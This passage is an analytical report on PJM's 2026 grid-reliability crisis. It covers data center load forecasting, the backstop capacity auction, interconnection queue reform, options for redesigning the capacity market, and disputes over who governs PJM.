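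The companies promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and to pay for power and equipment brought online for their data centers whether or not they use the electricity. If states wrote the second promise into contracts, it could protect other local customers from the cost of canceled projects, because a company that abandoned a data center would have to keep paying.

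The pledge alone, however, does not change anyone's electricity rate. It contains no specific new policies to help the companies finance or build energy projects, and state and local regulators would have to do much of the work, according to Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026). A commission could enforce a company's pledge by approving a rate or contract with the same terms. It would also need rules for companies that had not signed, such as developers that build data centers and rent them out.

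The companies and a state could also disagree about what the pledge covers. The backstop plants would serve the whole region, so a company might deny that they were built for its data centers. The January formula would excuse a company from the first round of charges if it had already bought enough new capacity of its own. A company that had not done so would find it harder to explain why the pledge did not apply.

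Some technology companies supported a central purchase. In February, the Cross-Sector Reliability Coalition (2026), made up of Amazon, the plant owner Talen and the developer CPV, asked PJM to make a single purchase starting no later than August 10. It said this would meet the signers' principles and make investors' revenue more certain. All three companies had an interest in starting the auction, because Talen and CPV could earn money from new plants and Amazon needs power for its data centers.

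When PJM filed its July plan, the Natural Resources Defense Council also welcomed the central idea of making new data centers supply their own power. Tom Rutigliano, a senior advocate there, wrote in a press release quoted by Utility Dive that this "might be the single best thing" PJM could have done to stabilize the grid. But he also wanted PJM to support state efforts to manage demand from existing data centers. The governors' promise covers only new ones.

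## Counting only firm demand in the load forecast

The signers asked PJM to count a new data center in its demand forecast only if the company behind it had made a real commitment. PJM was already doing much of this. In the forecast it published on January 14, 2026, two days before the White House event, only "firm" projects could affect the capacity auction. By early December it was applying stricter checks to the 2027 forecast, due in January. PJM could make these changes in its own manuals without waiting for FERC or the states.

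### Why a forecast costs money

PJM multiplies its forecast of peak demand by a reserve factor, about 0.94 for 2028/29, to decide how much capacity the region needs. On the steep part of that year's demand curve, without the price collar, another 100 MW of required capacity would raise the price by about $7 per MW-day. Across the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in July 2026, that increase would cost customers about $360 million a year. They would owe the money even if the data center that accounted for the extra 100 MW never opened.

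According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), the market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, found that forecasts of unbuilt data centers raised capacity prices by 61% in the December 2025 auction, while existing and committed ones added 4%. The 61% appears to describe the auction's total cost, since it matches the $6.2 billion that the monitor attributed to unbuilt data centers. Three auctions cost roughly $47 billion in total, of which the monitor attributed $23.1 billion to data centers of all kinds, but the article's headline attributes the full $47 billion to unbuilt ones.

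The price collar has weakened the link between the forecast and the price. If the requirement in July had been 6,000 MW lower, the price would still have been $325. For now, a moderate overestimate matters more for the backstop auction, because PJM bases the size of that purchase on the shortfall.

### How one data center can count three times

PJM has a queue for power plants waiting to connect to the grid, but none for large loads. Each July, it asks utilities to report these loads, and they respond with requests in September. PJM reviews the requests in the autumn and publishes the forecast in January. Twelve utilities presented requests on September 29, 2026, according to PJM (2026).

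A company looking for a site may ask several utilities for power and then build in only one place. Suppose it wants one 500 MW data center and applies in Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania. If all three utilities accurately report the requests they received, the forecast could include 1,500 MW for that one project.

PJM also risks counting existing data centers twice, because their past consumption is part of the commercial demand that its model projects into the future, and utilities report them as well. To avoid this, PJM removes data centers from the historical figures before it runs the model, then adds back the total it has accepted (Mooney, 2026, *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*).

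Data centers have asked Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, for about 70,000 MW, nearly three times its record peak of 24,678 MW (JoJack, 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*). Dominion Energy (2026) reported that by June 2026 only about 25,000 MW of this had projected connection dates through 2031, and that another 2,000 to 3,000 MW of requests was arriving every month. Dominion does not ask PJM to include all these requests in the forecast, but someone has to decide which ones are real.

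### What counts as a commitment

Under the Statement of Principles, a large new load would need a "meaningful and verifiable commitment" to be counted in the forecast. Any one of the examples Latham & Watkins lists would be enough: a signed energy service agreement, credit or collateral, or a similarly significant financial commitment.

The board's January plan is stricter than the signers' test for the years covered by a capacity auction. To be counted, a project needs a service contract or a construction commitment, plus a financial commitment such as collateral, a major investment in infrastructure or a long-term supply contract. The plan is looser for later years. PJM can include projects without a construction commitment if they have passed certain milestones, and it may count them at less than their full size. The forecast for those years does not affect the next auction, but PJM also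 uses it to plan transmission lines.

| Measure for the 2027 forecast | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Firm commitment | Near-term projects need a contract or construction commitment, plus money at stake | A committed project can still shrink, open late or fail |
| State review | Utilities give state regulators a chance to comment | The review is informal, and regulators need not respond |
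| Duplicate check | Utilities ask customers without firm contracts whether they have applied elsewhere | These projects do not count in the auction anyway |
| Third-party review | A consultant prepares its own forecast for comparison | PJM still makes the final decision |

The duplicate check should therefore improve the long-term forecast more than the auction. PJM removes a utility's uncommitted requests if the utility can't say how much of that demand is duplicated or justify leaving the figure out. In the auction, the firm commitment requirement is the main protection against duplicates, since few companies would want to sign contracts and post collateral for three sites when they need only one.

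PJM also adjusts for how quickly data centers grow and how much of their requested capacity they use. Unless a utility has evidence for different figures, PJM assumes that a data center takes three years to reach full demand and then uses 70% of the capacity it requested. A 500 MW data center that opened in summer 2027 and grew steadily would count as about 117 MW in summer 2028 and 350 MW in summer 2030.

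PJM hired Charles River Associates for the third-party review. The firm also runs PJM's matchmaking service for the backstop auction. Stover and Patria (2026) describe how the firm forecasts hourly data center demand from 2027 to 2047. It starts with the demand that would exist without constraints, then applies limits such as the availability of power and materials. It separately adds up individual projects and then reconciles the two results. The consultants were due to present their findings in October, but PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee* lists presentations of the data center forecast on November 2 and 24.

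### Evidence that utilities expect too much

The consulting firm Grid Strategies compared forecasts for the whole country and found that utilities together expected 90 GW of new demand by 2030, while other analysts expected closer to 65 GW, according to the National Governors Association. About 25 GW of the demand in the utilities' forecasts might therefore never appear, a gap the association describes as an overstatement of as much as 40%.

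The 25 GW gap reported in Grid Strategies' *Hard numbers and projections of data center impacts on power loads* concerns data centers, not factories or other new customers. The firm based its estimate on market analysts' reports. If those analysts underestimate data center demand, the gap is smaller than 25 GW. The comparison also covers the whole country, so it does not show that PJM's forecast is wrong by the same percentage.

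More direct evidence comes from PJM's region, where Exelon cut its estimate of "high probability" projects from 18 GW at the end of 2025 to 11 GW in July 2026. In *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), a letter to PJM, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel cited this cut as a sign that the current forecast was too high. The office also expected growing local opposition to data centers to stop some projects.

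### PJM's forecast revision in January 2026

PJM had already lowered its near-term forecast once. In January 2026 it cut the expected peak for summer 2027 from about 164 GW to 160 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026). But it raised its forecast for the more distant future:

| Summer | Change from the 2025 forecast |
|---|---|
| 2027 | About 3,700 MW lower |
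| 2028 | About 4,400 MW lower |
| 2029 | About 4,600 MW lower |
| 2031 | About 1,600 MW lower |
| 2040 | About 18,600 MW higher |

The 2028 figure comes from PA Environment Daily (2026) and the others from Mooney. PJM now expected demand to grow 3.6% a year over the next decade, up from 3.1%, and to reach about 222 GW in 2036.

The American Public Power Association reported that the firm-commitment rule reduced the amount of large load in the near-term forecast. That reduction lowered the summer 2026 forecast by 0.7%. A weaker economic outlook also lowered it by 0.5%, and electric vehicles by 0.1%.

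PJM had held its auction for 2027/28 a month earlier, using the old forecast. PA Environment Daily reported that the revision reduced the shortfall for that year from 6.6 GW to about 2.6 GW. The new shortfall was probably closer to 3 GW, because each 1,000 MW cut in peak demand lowers the requirement by only about 926 MW. Even with the new forecast, the region would have been about 2% short, and the price would still have reached the ceiling.

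### Another auction before another forecast

To avoid a repeat, Maryland's consumer advocate asked PJM in August to allow late changes to the amount it would buy in the auction for 2029/30. That auction was due in December 2026, shortly before the 2027 forecast.

Mills (2026) refused on September 1. He wrote that PJM would need a waiver from FERC, which would make the auction schedule uncertain. He also expected PJM's plan for new large loads to solve the problem by removing those without their own capacity from the auction's demand curve. FERC rejected most of that plan five weeks later.

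Mills's other argument, that it would take a "substantial load reduction" to bring the price below the ceiling, has held up better. If supply stays the same as in July and the demand curve keeps its shape, the requirement of 158,712 MW would have to fall by about 11,000 MW, so cutting a few thousand megawatts of doubtful projects would not lower the price. The advocates and the market monitor later asked for data centers to be taken out of the forecast altogether, which would be a much larger change.

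### From 6,831 MW to 630 MW

The backstop auction has no such ceiling, so the effect of a lower forecast is easier to see. Howland reported that in early November, Jefferies' analysts estimated the auction's target might fall from 6,831 MW to as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their large-load forecasts.

A small change in the forecast can have this effect because the target is the difference between two very large numbers:

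| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reliability requirement for 2028/29 | 156,013 MW |
| Capacity bought or committed by July 2026 | 149,182 MW |
| Shortfall and initial target | 6,831 MW |
| Jefferies' low estimate | 630 MW |
| Difference | 6,201 MW |
| Cut in forecast peak demand that would explain it | About 6,600 MW |

The last line, about 6,600 MW, is 6,201 MW divided by the reserve factor of 0.94. It assumes that lower forecasts explain the whole difference. A cut of that size is about 4% of the region's forecast peak, but it would eliminate 91% of the purchase. If data centers use 70% of the capacity they request, the cut corresponds to about 9,400 MW of requests.

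At the same rate, Exelon's 7 GW reduction would account for about 4,900 MW of peak demand. That would be most of the cut, but some of those projects were probably due after 2028, so not all of the 4,900 MW would count toward it.

With $500 contracts and an ordinary auction price of $325, the top-ups for 630 MW would cost customers about $40 million a year instead of $436 million. It makes sense to check the forecast before committing customers until 2043, and the delay of the auction to March 2027 gives PJM time to do so.

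The 630 MW target is Jefferies' estimate, not PJM's. PJM still has to finish reviewing the utilities' requests, publish the 2027 forecast in January and set the final target on April 28. New private contracts for capacity could reduce the target further, but if forecast peak demand were 1% higher than Jefferies' estimate implies, the target would rise to about 2,200 MW.

### The risk of forecasting too little

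Utilities may now have a reason to forecast too little demand. Developments Today's *PJM’s Latest Proposal Shows How Quickly Large-Load Growth Is Rewriting Power Planning* reports that Jefferies' analysts expected utilities to forecast conservatively because households could have to pay if PJM bought too much. Reporting less growth would also reduce a zone's share of the backstop cost, so the lower forecasts may partly reflect who will have to pay, as well as how many data centers will open.

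The firm-commitment test can also leave out real demand. If a company signs a contract just after its utility reports to PJM, PJM doesn't count that demand until the next year's forecast. If the data center opens quickly, PJM may have already held the main auction for the year it opens.

Data centers can use more power than PJM expects. PJM (2026) compared its 2025 forecast of large loads with their actual demand that July. Large loads in the Dominion zone used 5,563 MW, 12% more than the 4,970 MW forecast. In the four zones with published figures for actual demand, the total was 8,167 MW, 8% above the forecast. But PJM made this forecast only about six months earlier, when most of these data centers were probably already running. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well PJM can predict which projects will open in three years, which is the main source of doubt about the auction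 forecasts.

A large underestimate of demand could have severe consequences. A September 2026 study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator modeled a worst case with more than 13 days of power shortages a year, over 100 times PJM's standard of one day in ten years (reported in DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). This worst case is not a prediction, and the shortages would not necessarily affect the whole region or last all day.

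Both errors are also hard to correct. Customers cannot get out of the contracts if PJM buys too much. If it buys too little, PJM can raise the forecast a year later, but new gas plants would come too late. If PJM bought only 630 MW and half of the 6,600 MW removed from the forecast arrived anyway, the region would be about 3,100 MW short in 2028/29. A larger backstop auction would also do little to reduce that shortfall, so the stronger reason to buy more is the demand PJM expects in the 2030s.

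## Faster grid connections and a redesigned capacity market

The signers asked PJM to finish its studies of new power plants within 150 days and to redesign the capacity market in time for an auction planned for May 2027. By early December 2026, PJM had reopened its connection queue and created a faster track for a few large projects, but an ordinary application still took one to two years. It had also published three options for the capacity market but had not chosen one.

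### How PJM studies a new plant

A new plant changes the flow of power on the lines around it and can overload equipment far away. PJM therefore studies each plant before it may connect:

1. The developer applies, pays deposits and proves that it controls the site.
2. PJM adds the plant to computer models of the grid at different times of year and looks for overloads.
3. PJM estimates what it would cost to upgrade the grid and tells developers what they would have to pay.
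4. Some developers withdraw. This changes the results for the others, so PJM studies the remaining projects again.
5. The remaining developers sign connection agreements and can start building.

PJM used to study projects one by one in the order they applied. When a developer withdrew, PJM might have to redo the studies of projects further back in line. By February 2022 the backlog was so large that PJM closed the queue to new projects, according to the National Governors Association. The association cites an estimate that projects that opened in 2025 had spent more than eight years on average getting connected.

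pv magazine's *All 13 states in PJM grid region* (2022) reported that under PJM's plan for clearing the backlog, the operator would process no new requests until 2026 and then take two years to complete each study. The Organization of PJM States, which represents the region's utility regulators, called both periods "too long" but supported the plan as better than the existing process. FERC accepted the new rules in November 2022, and PJM began the transition in July 2023, according to a PJM filing (2025).

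PJM now studies projects in groups and requires developers to commit money at the start, which should discourage speculative applications. The first regular group closed to applications on April 27, 2026. PJM expects to sign agreements with the developers in that group in 2028, which is roughly the schedule the states objected to in 2022.

### What the 150-day limit would change

According to the National Governors Association, the 150-day limit would bring PJM into line with FERC's Order No. 2023, a national rule meant to speed up connections. The signers also wanted priority for certain projects already waiting to connect and for plants that win the backstop auction.

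PJM is far from 150 days if the limit covers the whole process, but it may be much closer if the limit covers only one round of study. For the group before the current one, PJM scheduled the second round from December 3, 2025, to June 5, 2026, or 184 days, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026). But developers in that group will not finish negotiating their agreements until February 2027.

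On November 16, PJM proposed a single review of power plants and large loads that would take a year. That would be an improvement for many projects but is still more than twice the signers' limit. PJM also hopes to save time with HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project that helps staff check application documents. Checking documents faster would not stop developers from withdrawing and forcing PJM to repeat its studies.

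Of the 811 projects that applied when the queue reopened, 715 passed the first checks, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). Together they could produce 201.5 GW at full output, more than the region's forecast peak demand. Natural gas makes up about half of that and batteries about 30%, while wind and solar projects without batteries make up less than 8%.

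Most of these projects will probably never open. Since 2020, PJM has processed more than 300 GW of projects, and developers have signed agreements for just over 100 GW. At the same rate, developers in the new group would sign agreements for about 67 GW. The stricter entry rules could raise that share, but some of the developers who sign will still not build their projects.

### The expedited track

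PJM's board wanted a faster track in place by August 2026. FERC approved it on June 9, effective July 31, so PJM met the deadline. The track is open to any type of plant, but the conditions are strict:

- PJM accepts up to ten projects a year, in the order they apply, and the track closes at the end of 2027.
- Each project must provide at least 250 MW of capacity after PJM's discount for reliability.
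- The state must commit to speeding up its decision on the plant's site.
- The plant must be able to open within three years of the application.

PJM expects developers to sign connection agreements about ten months after submitting a complete application. They must pay for all the grid upgrades their plants need and can't share the cost with other projects. The PJM board's January plan also required a nonrefundable $500,000 study fee and a deposit of $20,000 per megawatt, or half that deposit if the developer had a contract with a large load. For a 500 MW plant without such a contract, the deposit would be $10 million.

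Shapiro told FERC that ten projects a year might be too few to make much difference. Twenty projects of the minimum size would provide 5,000 MW, less than the 6,831 MW shortfall in the July 2026 auction, although some plants could be much larger. Vistra, which owns power plants, argued that PJM had not explained how the track would help in the next few capacity auctions. A plant whose developer applied in August 2026 could open as late as August 2029, more than a year after the 2028/29 shortage is due to begin.

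The size requirement was also controversial. PJM chose 250 MW as a compromise between 100 MW and 500 MW because it wanted its engineers to focus on projects that would add a lot of capacity. Few wind or solar farms could qualify, but PJM had at least four projects with four-hour batteries and 11 with ten-hour batteries that were large enough. *PJM Reforms in Progress*, an overview on the advocacy site ReliableGrid.org, argues that the rules essentially keep out batteries and renewable energy, which overstates the effect on batteries.

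FERC found that the track would help with the shortage while excluding projects unlikely to be ready in time. According to Energy Central, PJM might name the first ten projects in October 2026.

PJM's 2025 Reliability Resource Initiative was less ambitious. It selected 51 of 89 eligible projects, totaling 11.8 GW. Two thirds of that came from efficient gas plants, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Chooses 51 Generation Resource Projects To Address Near-Term Electricity Demand Growth*. PJM added these projects to a group it was already studying, so developers who applied in March 2025 will wait until early 2027 for their agreements. The new track could be much faster because it runs separately.

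According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM’s Replacement Generation Interconnection Process* (2026), FERC has also approved a separate process for plants that take over the connection rights of retiring ones. This should let some developers connect without waiting in the main queue.

PJM's July design for the backstop auction gave winners no special track for connecting to the grid. They could apply for the expedited track, but PJM will not announce the auction results until May 2027, and by then other developers may already have taken that year's ten places.

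### Plants with agreements that nobody is building

Faster studies would not help projects that have already finished them. In August 2026, PJM still counted 51 GW of projects that had signed agreements but were not yet operating. Even if PJM credited these projects with only a fifth of their full output, they would more than cover the July shortfall.

Slow state permits and slow PJM studies can both delay projects, so PJM and the states can blame each other. A FERC commissioner who supported the expedited track wrote that the region depended on states, power suppliers and developers to put "steel in the ground".

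The two problems are connected, however. While a developer waits years for an agreement, equipment prices may rise and the original financing may no longer work. A study can also end with a bill so large that the project is no longer worth building, as happened with CPV Oregon. *Powering Reliability Through Market Design Workshop* (O'Connell, 2026), a presentation by the head of the energy consulting group GridLab, lists long waits and high upgrade costs as obstacles to new plants.

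In January, PJM's board wrote that many projects with agreements were not moving quickly to construction "despite historically high-capacity prices". It took this as evidence that the capacity market itself might need to change.

### Why a one-year price may not pay for a plant

A gas plant can run for decades, but the capacity auction guarantees its price for only one year. The 2028/29 price is about 11 times the 2024/25 price, and a bank that lends for 20 years has to consider that prices could fall back.

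When PJM created the market, developers could build a plant in about three years and were willing to invest based on the auction prices they expected. *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, a presentation by PJM's chief economist (Graf, 2026), reports that a new plant now takes four to six years or more, while a data center can connect in two or three, and that the cost of building an efficient gas plant has roughly doubled. Even an auction held three years ahead is now too late for a developer who waits for the result before starting work.

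The market worked while demand grew slowly. Private investors built over 40 GW of new plants without guarantees from customers, but the market did not have to attract many plants at once.

PJM calls the current problem a "credibility trap". Customers without long-term contracts pay high prices almost immediately, so politicians step in to lower them, as they did with the price collar. Investors expect this and discount the high prices when they decide whether to build, so the shortage continues and prices stay high.

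PJM blames the trap on a lack of long-term contracts. The market's designers assumed suppliers would use these contracts to protect most customers from sudden price increases, but nobody made sure they did.

### Three ways to redesign the market

On May 6, 2026, PJM published a 70-page paper called *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, which set out three options. David Mills, whom PJM had named its permanent chief executive five days earlier, called the current situation "not tenable", Utility Dive reported. PJM did not recommend an option and said the region could combine them.

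| Option | Main change | PJM's estimate of the time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Path A: long-term contracts | Suppliers buy most of their capacity years ahead | 2 to 4 years |
| Path B: different levels of reliability | Some customers lose power before others in a shortage | Some changes soon, others much later |
| Path C: a larger role for the energy market | Plants earn more from electricity and less from capacity | About a decade |

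#### Long-term contracts

Under Path A, suppliers would have to cover most of their customers' needs with long-term contracts before each capacity auction. Suppose a supplier needs 1,000 MW and the auction price rises from $100 to $500 per MW-day. If it buys everything in the auction, its annual cost rises from $36.5 million to $182.5 million. If it has already bought 900 MW at $300, its cost rises only from $102.2 million to $116.8 million.

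The main drawback, also shown in the example, is that the supplier with contracts pays almost three times as much as the one without them when capacity is cheap. Customers would take on some of the risk that investors bear now. Suppliers forced to sign contracts during a shortage might also get bad terms, so PJM wants a transition period and protection against market power.

Suppliers could find their own contracts, or PJM could buy capacity for several years at a time on their behalf. In January, PJM's board wrote that PJM should not be a long-term buyer after the backstop auction.

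PJM later asked for papers on the options and received 33, which it lists on its *Powering Reliability Through Market Design Workshops* page. Several explore longer contracts. The consulting firm Grid Strategies proposed state-driven contracts, while Katya Evans, Abraham Silverman and Suzanne Glatz wrote about adding longer contracts to PJM's capacity market.

#### Different levels of reliability

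In a shortage, PJM cannot send power only to customers whose suppliers planned ahead. Utilities share the power cuts, so a supplier that did nothing may get the same reliability as one that paid for a new plant. This is one reason PJM buys capacity for everyone.

Path B would change who loses power first. It could start by cutting power first to new data centers that bring no new supply, as in "connect and manage". States could later choose higher or lower reliability for their customers, or offer different levels to different kinds of customers.

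News From The States links this option to a requirement for large loads that both the governors and the Trump administration backed. But PJM would find it hard to carry out even the narrow version alone, because FERC ruled against most of its data center plan in October. The broader versions would require FERC, state regulators and state legislatures to work together.

#### A larger role for the energy market

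Plants need capacity payments partly because limits on electricity prices keep them from earning enough during shortages. Path C would let those prices rise much higher, so plants would earn more for producing power when the region needs it most. Suppliers would sign long-term contracts for electricity to protect their customers.

Prices during shortages could be very high. A plant that earns $325 per megawatt-day for capacity receives about $118,600 per megawatt each year. To earn the same amount in 20 hours of shortage, it would need about $5,900 per megawatt-hour on top of the normal price. In a year without shortages, it would earn none of this unless it had a contract.

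GridLab and the energy research group RMI support Path C in their joint paper, *Put the Money Where the MWhs Are*. PJM sees an advantage for investors, because banks are more willing to lend against long-term electricity contracts than against capacity contracts. But it warns that Path C would not solve the shortages of 2027 or 2028.

#### Is the market the main problem?

The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate rejected how PJM presented the choice. Its *Revisiting Root Causes and Their Implications* (2026) attributes the shortage to data centers connecting faster than the region can add capacity to serve them. In a report for New Jersey's regulator, Lahvis and colleagues also called for reforms that would make data centers bear the costs and risks of serving them. New Jersey plans to begin doing this under a 2026 law.

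The advocate is probably right about the main cause of the shortage, but slowing data centers' connections would not make income more predictable for developers of new plants. PJM's options address that problem, though they would take years to help customers paying high prices now.

### Will new rules be ready by May 2027?

PJM plans to return to buying capacity three years ahead with the May 2027 auction, which is for 2030/31, according to its *Planning Parameter Deadline Reform* (2026). PJM finished its analysis for the market redesign in the first half of 2026, as the board had ordered, and began holding workshops, but it was still holding them in November. After the workshops, PJM plans to develop proposals with its members, and the board must then send any changes to FERC. FERC normally takes about 60 days, so PJM would have to file an entire new market design by about the beginning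 of March 2027 to use it in the May auction.

A full redesign by May is therefore very unlikely. PJM estimates that even Path A would take until at least 2028. PJM could make smaller changes sooner, such as reforms to the market for reserve power, which it wants to pursue whichever option the region chooses.

This delay could be expensive. Unless PJM extends the price collar again, the May 2027 auction will be the first since July 2024 without one, and its market design will probably be much the same. If the price jumped sharply, the governors would be under pressure to ask for another cap. PJM says it wants to end this cycle of price spikes and caps.

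### Who gets to change PJM's rules

The Statement of Principles left out the states' demand for more influence over PJM, which became one of the main disputes of 2026. Besides the two board seats they had requested in 2025, the states now wanted the right to propose rules to FERC themselves.

PJM's board has these filing rights, under Section 205 of the Federal Power Act, for the capacity market, so it could extend the price collar on its own. It does not have them for the energy market or regional transmission planning. PJM's members could therefore obstruct Path C even if the board and every governor supported it.

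FERC held a conference on PJM's governance on July 23. *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September* (Howland, 2026) reports broad support for a more independent board and more influence for states. FERC Chair Swett said PJM faced a "grave legitimacy crisis" and gave its members until the end of September to agree on reforms.

In August, PJM proposed a package that PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Outlines Governance Reforms* (2026) describes. It would have:

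- made members' votes advisory instead of binding
- given PJM filing rights for the energy market and transmission planning
- let the Organization of PJM States use PJM's filing rights on some questions about capacity, subject to conditions that included a members' vote
- put representatives chosen by the states on the committee that nominates board members

FERC's mediators began confidential talks on September 1. On September 30, PJM's members considered three plans, one each from PJM, consumer advocates and a group of members, and approved only the group's plan. PJM acknowledged in its report to FERC that the Organization of PJM States and the PJM Governors' Collaborative were not satisfied with the result (quoted in Altenburg, 2026, *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM*).

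According to *Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator* (Power Play NJ, 2026), the members' plan would give states somewhat more say but let companies block the proposals that states want to send to FERC. This advocacy newsletter opposes the plan, but the states' own dissatisfaction supports its criticism. Unsurprisingly, the companies voted against PJM's request that they give up some of their power.

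#### Could FERC give states more power?

Lawyers disagree about how far FERC can go. Kelliher (2026), a former FERC chair, argued in *States cannot be granted filing rights under Section 205* that FERC should reject sharing these filing rights with states. The think tank R Street told FERC that PJM's board could choose to share its own rights over capacity questions. These positions conflict only in part, because the board could share its rights voluntarily without an order from FERC.

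In *FERC has options for modernizing PJM’s governance*, Peskoe (2026) of Harvard Law School saw more room for FERC to act, arguing that the commission could change who holds filing rights and adjust PJM's nominating committee. The law firm Perkins Coie was more cautious. Its *PJM Proposes Reliability Reset While FERC Questions Its Governance* describes FERC's direct control over governance as limited, although the commission can still influence PJM through the market rules it reviews.

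Voluntary agreements have also been difficult. PJM's transmission owners proposed letting PJM make planning decisions without its members' approval, but FERC rejected the proposal. A federal appeals court upheld the rejection in June 2026, according to *DC Circ. Backs FERC Rejection Of Grid-Planning Deal* (Dreid, 2026).

As of November 2, FERC had not carried out its threat to impose reforms. That day, Consumers for Better Grid's *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026) urged FERC to reject the members' plan and give states a formal role.
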